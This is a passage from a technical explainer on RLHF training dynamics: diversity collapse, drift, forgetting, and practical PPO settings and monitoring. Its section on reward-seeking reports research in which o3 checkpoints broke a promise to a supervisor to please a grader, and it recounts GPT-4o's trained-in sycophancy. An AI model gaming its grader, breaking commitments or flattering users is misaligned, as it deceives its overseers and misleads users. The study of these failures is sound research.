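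In one paper's experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. The claim in the paper's title explains only part of this result. The ideal policy would have kept some of both answers, so the training process must have caused the complete loss of one, and especially the runs that settled on 2.

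Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every response that scores above a threshold. It picks one such response, $z$, as an anchor and gives each of the others the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Rare responses above the threshold get a bonus just large enough to offset their low probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the closed-form solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$ is then the same for all responses above the threshold, so the ideal policy produces them equally often.

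GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on creative questions with a learned reward model and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. A second reward model scored the results. The last column gives a measure of how many functionally different responses the policy wrote per prompt.

| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
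| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

MARA with the forward KL penalty beats RLOO by about two standard errors in each of the last two columns, which is encouraging but not conclusive. GRPO and RLOO barely reduced the number of distinct responses, so there was little collapse to prevent. Embedding diversity fell with every method, including MARA, from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193. The higher scores from the second reward model could mean that MARA reduces over-optimisation, since a response already above the threshold gains nothing by scoring even higher.

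### Entropy bonuses, wider clipping and diversity rewards

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective. The KL penalty already contains such a bonus, because

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of whole responses. The second term favours text that is likely under the reference model. A plain entropy bonus lacks this term, so it rewards random words as readily as sensible alternatives. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy can reach 10.4 nats per token, which leaves a lot of room for the bonus to outgrow the reward. Zheng and colleagues limited their bonus with a threshold, and changing that threshold by 10% made training fail. They found no clear advantage over the KL penalty. Cui and colleagues also found simple entropy bonuses ineffective.

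Asymmetric clipping, often called clip-higher, raises only PPO's upper limit on the probability ratio. This mainly helps rare tokens, which the usual limit restricts most. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this with an analysis of how each limit affects entropy. The change has no effect when the program makes only one update on each batch of fresh text.

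Cui and colleagues propose two more selective methods. Clip-Cov drops the gradient for a few randomly chosen tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the training library's documentation, compares them with GRPO on seven maths benchmarks. The averages below are plain means of the seven scores and differ slightly from those on the page.

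| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B on AIME 2024 | 32B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

With the larger model, clip-higher gained 14 points on AIME but lost 7 on the easier MATH-500 problems. The selective methods did better overall, and KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did once GRPO's had levelled off. These results are better evidence than the fitted curve that preserving entropy can help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on reinforcement learning, describes switching from clip-higher to Clip-Cov with a clipping ratio of 0.0002.

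All these benchmark results come from training with verifiable rewards. With a learned reward model, more exploration may also lead the policy to responses that the reward model scores too highly, so higher entropy alone does not show that training is succeeding.

Diversity rewards encourage variety among whole responses, for example by giving a response extra reward for differing from others to the same prompt. Li and colleagues train for diversity and quality together. If a diversity bonus is simply added to the quality score, it can reward nonsense for being different, so the quality score has to limit how much reward unusual responses can receive. The way difference is measured also matters, because the Olmo models' responses became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning.

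*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that image generators trained with learned rewards can start producing less varied images even while the policy's entropy stays constant. The paper proposes adding a measure of perceptual variety to the reward instead.

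## Drift in habits and abilities the reward does not measure

Training can have side effects that the reward does not measure, including less varied responses, verbal tics, flattery and worse translation. They arise because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an update meant for one kind of response can change many others. OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of two such cases.

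### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

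An invented example shows how a modest change in the mix can do this. Suppose the old reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below an honest one. A new signal with a weight of 0.5 scores the flattering answer 0.8 points higher, so the flattering answer's total reward is now 0.1 points above the honest one's. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the ideal policy's odds of flattering rise from $e^{-6}$ (about 1/400) times the reference model's odds to $e^{2}$ (about seven) times.

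OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish results from training runs that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed.

The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just started to reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

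The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given before every conversation), which reduced the sycophancy without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

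### The goblins

The second case was sillier but shows more about how a habit spreads. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

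ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The model was instructed to use playful language in this style, but that explained only part of the pattern. OpenAI therefore compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the responses containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

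Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Roughly this would happen if training had raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount with or without the instructions. Adding 1 to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by about 2.7, whether that probability started at one in a thousand or one in a million.

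The habit then got into the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where developers reuse responses from reinforcement learning as examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

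OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed its reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress those words. The comparison of rewards is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured the habit. The evidence that the habit spread from that personality is weaker, because OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the reward.

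### Why the curves can look normal

OpenAI notes that no failing test or spiking training metric pointed to the goblins. This may be because such a change can add very little to the KL divergence. Suppose one response in 1,000 contained the word "goblin" before training. A rise of 175%, to 2.75 in 1,000, could add as little as about 0.001 nats to the divergence of a whole response, in a run where the total may be 10 nats or more. Even a policy that mentioned a goblin in every response might add only 6.9 nats. A test set of 500 responses would be unlikely to reveal the 175% rise either, since the expected number with a goblin would go from 0.5 to 1.4.

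Sycophancy affects many more responses, so it should raise the KL divergence more. But the divergence rises in every run that learns anything, and a rise of 10 nats could come from clearer explanations or from flattery. The reward curve is no better as a warning, because any habit that raises the reward looks like progress.

The usual reading also covers only the prompts in the training batch. If these are all in English, it does not directly show whether the policy's French has changed.

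The KL divergence also measures drift only from the current reference model. Once the SFT data includes mentions of goblins, the next reference model already mentions them, so the KL divergence at the start of the next run is zero. The KL penalty then discourages the policy from dropping the habit.

### Lost abilities and pretraining gradients

The alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT is the same kind of drift, but in abilities such as French-to-English translation instead of habits. Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text throughout reinforcement learning. If $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data, the policy maximises

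$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

At each step, the program computes one gradient from the scored responses and another from predicting the next token in the pretraining text, multiplies the second by $\gamma$ and adds the two. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 27.8. The gradients oppose each other wherever the reward would push the policy away from predicting ordinary text well. The pretraining text includes French, so the second gradient covers French even if no training prompt does.

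This reduced the losses on all the affected tests, although reading comprehension and translation remained below GPT-3's level. Labelers liked the responses about as much as before, except for a slight drop in the larger models on one set of prompts. By contrast, raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not repair the losses, and it lowered the reward considerably. One likely reason is that the penalty pulls the policy towards the SFT model, so it cannot restore anything that supervised fine-tuning had already damaged.

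### Averaging the weights

Few teams outside the large laboratories have the pretraining data for the models they use. Weight averaging needs only the model from before reinforcement learning, with weights $\theta_0$, and the one from after, with weights $\theta$. The averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

If one weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after, setting $\alpha = 0.6$ gives 0.26. The calculation takes minutes, and a team can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

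*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared this with other remedies on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the experiments used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, the learned reward model picks the best, and the program fine-tunes the model on the selected responses before sampling again. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too, so testing it only early in training would have missed the loss.

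Every remedy reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward, so the methods are compared by how much ability each preserved at a given reward. Weight averaging did better than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, penalties on the distance between old and new weights, and training the policy to match the old model's outputs. Averaging also compared well with a KL penalty under PPO.

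A simple calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose old abilities are at their best at $\theta_0$, the reward is at its best at $\theta$, and both fall off with the square of the distance. The halfway point then keeps three quarters of the gain in reward and suffers only a quarter of the damage to old abilities. But early stopping would benefit in the same way, so this does not explain why averaging did better. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and that an averaged model can use both sets, which helps when any one feature is unreliable. This should work best in the lower layers, where very different tasks need similar information about words, and averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the old abilities.

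They used this to refine the method by dividing the network into several parts and choosing a separate $\alpha$ for each. This improved the trade-off further, and the result also held for other training algorithms and for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

WARP, a method from 2024, averages model weights at three stages. It uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference model for the KL penalty, then merges several separately trained policies, and finally moves the merged weights part of the way back to the initial weights. The result can be the starting point for another round.

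### Resets, small updates and rehearsal

Elastic Reset, from 2023, periodically moves the policy back towards its starting point. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At intervals, it copies that average into the policy, then sets the average to the starting weights. The policy loses some reward at each reset and then learns it again. The idea is that the policy regains reward faster than it drifts.

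ProRL, a 2025 method for long training with verifiable rewards, instead uses the reference resets described earlier and also clears the optimiser's memory of past steps. This lets the policy keep improving when the penalty would otherwise hold it back. Resetting the reference is a doubtful way to protect old abilities, because the new reference model also lacks whatever the policy has already lost. A team that resets the reference should still compare the policy with the original model.

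Another approach limits how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that PPO made a 7-billion-parameter model's answers less factual, and that using low-rank updates largely avoided this. Lin and colleagues also tested LoRA, and found that it too reduced forgetting but achieved less reward. Training fewer numbers does not guarantee that the model's behavior will change little, since a change in a few important directions can still alter the output a great deal.

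Rehearsal means mixing examples of old tasks into the new training. InstructGPT's training did a version of this by adding gradients from pretraining text. Lin and colleagues tried replaying up to four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data, but weight averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. They point out that this was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Rehearsal is better suited to protecting a short list of abilities that a team knows it needs, such as translation for a company with French customers, than to protecting everything the model can do.

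### Why training on one's own samples forgets less

All these methods try to limit the forgetting that training causes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied why some kinds of training cause much less forgetting than others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks for common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They did this dozens of times with supervised fine-tuning and dozens of times with GRPO, which used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept far more of their old abilities. On maths, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses of old abilities.

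To find out what determines how much a network forgets, they used one small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, counting any even digit as a right answer for an even image. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how far its accuracy on clothing fell. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

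| Measurement | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 96% |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in weights, three measures | 34–58% |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 52–55% |

All the distances between outputs are measured only on the new task, so a team can log the KL divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. In the Qwen models, the first measurement explained 71% of the variation. The second row gives the KL divergence in the direction that RLHF programs normally estimate.

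The digit example also shows why reinforcement learning changes the network less than supervised training can. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. The nearest policy that is always right drops the odd answers and keeps "4" and "8" in the same ratio. Its KL divergence from the original is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.5 nats. Supervised training on the label "8" alone would lead to equally correct answers but move the network 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the nearest perfect policy without an explicit KL penalty.

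Two experiments tested whether forgetting depends on the training algorithm or on the distribution the model learns. In one, a network trained on supervised labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible for the digits forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself.

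The outcome depended mainly on whether the answers were sampled from the current model, and little on whether training used bad answers. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used both good and bad answers from elsewhere behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

### Does this carry over to learned reward models?

This applies only in part to training against a reward model, because a perfect policy means something different there. If the reference model solves a maths problem 30% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.2 nats, away. With a reward model and no penalty, the target is the single highest-scoring response. If that response is a 50-token summary and the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.4, the distance is about 46 nats. Even if the policy still takes the shortest route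 to its target, it has to move much further from the reference model.

Results from two teams show that sampling from the current policy is not enough to prevent forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues' policy trained on its own samples, with a KL penalty, and still lost abilities. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, translation got worse throughout rejection sampling, which is close to the version of reinforcement learning that uses only good answers, except that a reward model decides which answers are good. Neither team compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal performance, so these results do not contradict the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less.

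The link between KL divergence and forgetting seems more likely to hold with a learned reward, because it concerns how far the outputs have moved, not what moved them. But the curve is unlikely to be the same for every task. A divergence of ten nats may harm arithmetic if it comes from refusing to answer, but not if it comes from extra politeness. Shenfeld and colleagues used only rewards of 0 or 1, and they say that very large models and training on older samples remain untested. They also have no explanation for why moving further on one task damages others.

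### Habits that spread because they score well

Forgetting happens without the reward favouring it. Other traits spread because they raise the reward, even though nobody meant to reward them. In the simplest model, a share $p$ of responses has some trait, and these responses score $\Delta$ higher on average than the rest. A small step that reweights responses by their reward changes the share by an amount proportional to

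$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$, this is 0.0001 when one response in 1,000 has the trait and 0.025 when half of them do. A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first and then much faster, which is roughly what happened with the goblins. The trait spreads just as well if it doesn't cause the higher score itself but tends to accompany something that does, such as a lively style.

A model could raise its reward on almost any task by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) attempts to measure this tendency. It is hard to measure because a model that follows its developers' intentions behaves identically to one that follows the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Telling the model in the prompt that the two differ doesn't work well, because a capable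 model may recognise the test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

So the researchers changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of it on different sets of synthetic documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference in their behavior shows whether the model follows what the grader rewards or what OpenAI's leadership values.

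They applied this to models saved at different points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Saved model | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

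A second experiment provided evidence against the explanation that the late model had simply absorbed the documents better. It attributed harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, to graders, users or developers. Across 14 coding tests, the model's average tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little or not at all. The rise varied considerably between tests. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tasks had a larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

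Højmark and colleagues count a learned reward model as a grader, but their promise experiment used an automatic grader for checkable tasks, and they did not test training on human preferences. The GPT-4o case is not evidence that the model tracked its grader, because a policy can learn to flatter when flattery scores well without representing who is scoring it or why. The distinction matters for repairs because more examples in which flattery scores badly should reduce flattery, but a model that tracks its grader may learn only that this grader penalizes flattery and still score perfectly.

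### Varied training and general habits

A habit that works on every task may have an advantage over one that works on a single task, and this advantage could grow with the number of tasks. Suppose one update raises a habit's logit by 0.01 on the task where it occurred and by 0.001 on every other task. With 100 tasks and one update per task in each round, the logit of a habit rewarded on all of them rises by about 0.11 per round on each task, while that of a habit rewarded on only one rises by 0.01 there.

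The blog post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this idea. Each response either reasons about the reward or relies on task-specific skills, and training improves whichever approach the policy uses more. Reasoning about the reward wins if it starts out more effective or improves faster. More varied training makes it more likely to win, provided it carries over between tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do. One of the model's stated assumptions is that improving one approach does not improve the other. The post had no experiments to support the model, and readers fairly objected that general skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks.

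Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. This is a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Such measurements could help check the toy model's prediction about varied training. The standard advice to broaden the training prompts leaves fewer abilities unmeasured, but if that prediction is right, it also gives an advantage to any habit that graders reward in general.

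The same spread can work in developers' favour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an otherwise ordinary training run at OpenAI and added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and admitting uncertainty. The resulting model did better than one trained for just as long without that data on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, cheating and harmful advice. When all the added data concerned health, the model also improved on tests unrelated to health, and when the data excluded health and science, its answers to medical questions still improved.

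Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained model and a comparison model on bad medical advice. The trained model became somewhat worse on health, but its behaviour in other areas declined far less than the comparison model's. The comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so the smaller decline may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than to the traits it rewarded.

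## Settings, monitoring and recovery in a working training script

Most of the faults described so far produce no error message, so a run can finish normally and still produce a damaged model. A team therefore needs to test the script before the first update, log metrics that can reveal these faults during training, and save checkpoints often enough to return to one from before the damage.

### The loop in order

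This outline follows the settings that Huang and colleagues used for Reddit summaries.

```
policy       = load(SFT model)
reference    = load(SFT model), frozen
reward_model = load(reward model), frozen
value_model  = load(reward model)
turn off dropout and run the start-up checks

repeat until one million episodes:
    take the next 512 prompts (reshuffle when they run out)
    sample 53 tokens per prompt, cut after the first end token
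    store log-probabilities (policy, reference) and predicted values
    score each response, with a penalty if it has no end token
    combine scores and KL penalty into per-token rewards
    compute advantages and value targets
    update the policy and the value model four times
    log the signals and print some responses
    at intervals: save everything and run the held-out tests
```

There were 116,722 prompts, so the policy answered each one about 8.6 times. For their largest models, Huang and colleagues moved the reference model and the reward model from GPU memory to main memory.

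The OpenRLHF library (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each of the four models its own group of processors. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one iteration over 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds, including 263 for sampling and 171 for updates.

### Checks before the first update

The policy and the reference model start with the same weights, so every token's log-ratio and the KL divergence should be zero at the start. The script can test this on a few dozen responses. It should check each token separately, because positive and negative log-ratios can cancel in the average. A nonzero log-ratio can mean that dropout is active, the reference model was loaded from the wrong file, or the two models use different number formats.

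On the first pass over a batch, the probability ratio should be 1 for every token, because the policy has not changed since it generated the text. If the script uses probabilities stored by separate generation software, the ratios will only be close to 1. A common cause of larger differences is a mismatch in temperature, the number by which the program divides the logits before converting them to probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.2 at a temperature of 1.0, and the only alternative has 0.8, the first token's probability falls to 0.12 at a temperature of 0.7. A script that samples at 0.7 but computes the new probabilities at 1.0 would therefore give that token a ratio of 1.65 before any training, well outside PPO's clipping range.

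The padding token and the end token must be different for scoring as well as for supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' code finds the end token by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one position. If the two tokens are the same, the first match is the end token itself, so the code steps back to the last word and reads the score there. For the summary quoted earlier, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65.

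The reward model should also give a response almost the same score in the training script as in the script that measured its accuracy. Padding prompts on the left instead of the right changed the average score of Huang and colleagues' largest reward model by only 0.0005. A difference of half a point likely means that the two scripts format the text differently. Huang and colleagues put exactly one space between the prompt's closing "TL;DR:" and the summary, and they shortened long posts by dropping the last paragraph instead of cutting a sentence in half. Printing a few complete inputs, with special tokens visible, is the quickest way to find these differences.

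A short run with the learning rate set to zero tests the rest of the loop. The KL divergence should stay at zero and the ratios at 1 through all four updates, while the average score should vary only by chance. If the script uses separate software to generate text, it should check after the first real update that this software has received the new weights. Otherwise the software may keep sampling from the starting policy.

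### Published settings

The table gives settings for PPO with a learned reward model. Three of the rows come from the libraries OpenRLHF, trlX and TRL. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) describe *trlX*, which was among the first built for large models, and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents TRL's current defaults. "Updates per batch" is the number of gradient steps between rounds of sampling.

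| Year | Source | Policy | Learning rate | Episodes per batch | Updates per batch | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 | – | 512 (summaries) | – | Fixed, or adjusted to a target KL |
| 2023 | Havrilla and colleagues | Pythia, up to 20B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | At least 128 | Four passes | 0.005 |
| 2023 | Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA 3B | 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 32 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
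| 2024 | Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 2024 | Hu and colleagues (OpenRLHF) | Llama 2 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (value model 9 × 10⁻⁶) | 1,024 | 8 | 0.01 (example script) |
| Current | Hugging Face (TRL) | Pythia 1B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 per processor | 4 | 0.05 |

The PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* (2025), mentioned earlier, used a still lower learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

A higher learning rate speeds up progress but makes each update noisier. The rates in the table are hard to compare because the runs differ in length. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in one update, so adding up the rates over a run gives a crude limit on how far a weight can move. Huang and colleagues made about 7,800 updates while the rate fell steadily to zero, which gives a limit of 0.012. If the OpenRLHF run used each of its 80,000 prompts once,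 it made about 625 updates, which gives a limit of at most 0.0003. That is less than a thirtieth of the limit for Huang and colleagues' run, although the learning rate was a sixth of theirs.

Larger batches reduce noise but require more sampling per update. Havrilla and colleagues found that using at least 128 episodes per batch made runs more stable and more consistent with one another. Lin and colleagues found both 128 and 2,048 unstable and settled on 512. The larger size may have failed because the policy trained for too long on text sampled from an older version of itself. They updated on 32 episodes at a time and went through each batch twice, so if they kept those settings, a batch of 2,048 meant 128 updates before the policy sampled again. A team that enlarges its batches should probably enlarge its minibatches too.

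Lin and colleagues also give the most useful evidence on β, from more than 20 runs. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller β led to a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. Havrilla and colleagues used 0.005 successfully, but they trained only eight of the model's layers, which itself limits drift, and divided the rewards by a running standard deviation, which changes the effect of a given β.

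The clipping range transfers even less well between algorithms. PPO usually uses 0.2. GSPO clips an average ratio for the whole response, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives limits of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, so using PPO's 0.2 in GSPO would effectively turn clipping off.

Lowering the sampling temperature improves the quality of samples but reduces exploration. Huang and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, while Lin and colleagues sampled at 1.0. When Lin and colleagues trained only low-rank corrections to the weights, they raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ and went through each batch four times. They suggest that this version may reach a higher reward because the models with all their weights trained collapse first.

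### How much depends on the seed

Two of Huang and colleagues' four small policies over-optimised badly with settings that worked for the other two. Four runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well, since two failures in four are compatible with any rate from 7% to 93%. Even if half of all seeds fail, three runs in a row will all succeed one time in eight.

Each of their seeds covered supervised fine-tuning and the reward model as well as PPO, so the results don't show which stage caused the failures. Reward models from different seeds can look the same in tests and still behave differently in training. Among the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points between seeds (one standard deviation), but the average score varied by 2.4 points. Shifting the scores to a common zero removes that difference, but it doesn't change the spread of the scores,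 which varied by about 15%, so the same β acts as a stronger penalty with some seeds than with others.

Lin and colleagues ran PPO with three seeds and kept the best model. This is reasonable for a team that needs one good model, but it makes comparisons unfair. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical run, so if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, choosing the best adds about 1.7 points.

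Evaluation adds noise even when each method is run only once. OpenRLHF's PPO model won 63.5% of comparisons with the SFT model, and a DPO model won 60.1%. With 160 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the results show that both methods helped, but the gap between them is too small to tell which was better.

### Reading the logs

TRL's PPO trainer logs 17 numbers, and several are easy to misread. A rise in the average reward after the KL penalty does not show that training is working, because Huang and colleagues' two over-optimised runs had the highest values. Hugging Face describes this number as the ultimate objective, which should keep rising if training works.

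The script logs two KL divergences. `objective/kl` is measured between the current policy and the reference model, and `policy/approxkl_avg` between consecutive policies. `policy/approxkl_avg` can stay small and steady throughout a run even if `objective/kl` reaches 80 nats.

TRL also logs two entropies. `objective/entropy` is the sum of the negative log-probabilities over a whole response, so it grows with length. If responses grow from 50 tokens at 0.5 nats each to 100 tokens at 0.3, it rises from 25 to 30 even though the policy has become less varied at each position. `policy/entropy_avg` is an average per position, so it would fall.

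Hugging Face advises investigating if the average probability ratio is as high as 2 or as low as 0.1. The average can be close to 1 even when a few tokens have extreme ratios, so the variance is a better warning. For example, if 999 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 20, the average is 1.02 but the variance is 0.36.

The value loss depends on how spread out the rewards are, so it can double without the predictions getting worse. A more useful number is the explained variance:

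$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_t)}$$

where $\hat G_t$ is the value target and $V(s_t)$ the prediction. It is 1 for perfect predictions, and 0 for a value model that always predicts the same number.

None of these numbers would have shown that a policy had stopped putting spaces between words, so someone has to read the responses. By default, TRL prints samples only ten times per run, or once every 195 batches in a run like Huang and colleagues'. Printing five responses from every batch adds almost no overhead.

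| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL both rise quickly | Over-optimisation, or ordinary learning | Have people compare responses from several saved policies | Return to the best saved policy, then raise β or collect new comparisons |
| Entropy falls early | The policy is settling on a few responses | Sample 16 responses to each of 50 prompts and compare their meaning | Lower the learning rate, strengthen the KL penalty, or use selective methods such as KL-Cov |
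| Length surges | The reward model favours length, or responses no longer end | Compare scores within length bands, and count end tokens | Correct the reward model's training data, or penalise missing end tokens |
| Value loss spikes | The value model has fallen behind, or the scale of the rewards has changed | Check the explained variance and the spread of the scores | Go back, and retrain the value model with the policy frozen |
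| KL stays below zero | The text did not come from the policy's own distribution, or the sum includes padding | Print the log-ratio at each position for ten responses | Correct the sampling settings or the mask |

The first row is the hardest to judge because healthy runs show the same pattern early on. Negative KL nearly always indicates a bug, which makes it the easiest to judge. There is no point in changing β or the learning rate until someone has found the bug.

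### Going back after a collapse

Lin and colleagues describe PPO runs that failed. The policy would suddenly refuse to answer or stop mid-sentence, and the average response length and reward fell. The value loss rose sharply before or during the collapse, so they tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the value model, but none of these helped much.

Restarting from an earlier policy worked better. They saved the models at every iteration, and after a collapse they went back to the policy from three iterations earlier. They replaced the value model with a fresh one and trained only the value model for one iteration, then resumed normal training. The idea came from the pretraining of Google's PaLM, where engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss spiked.

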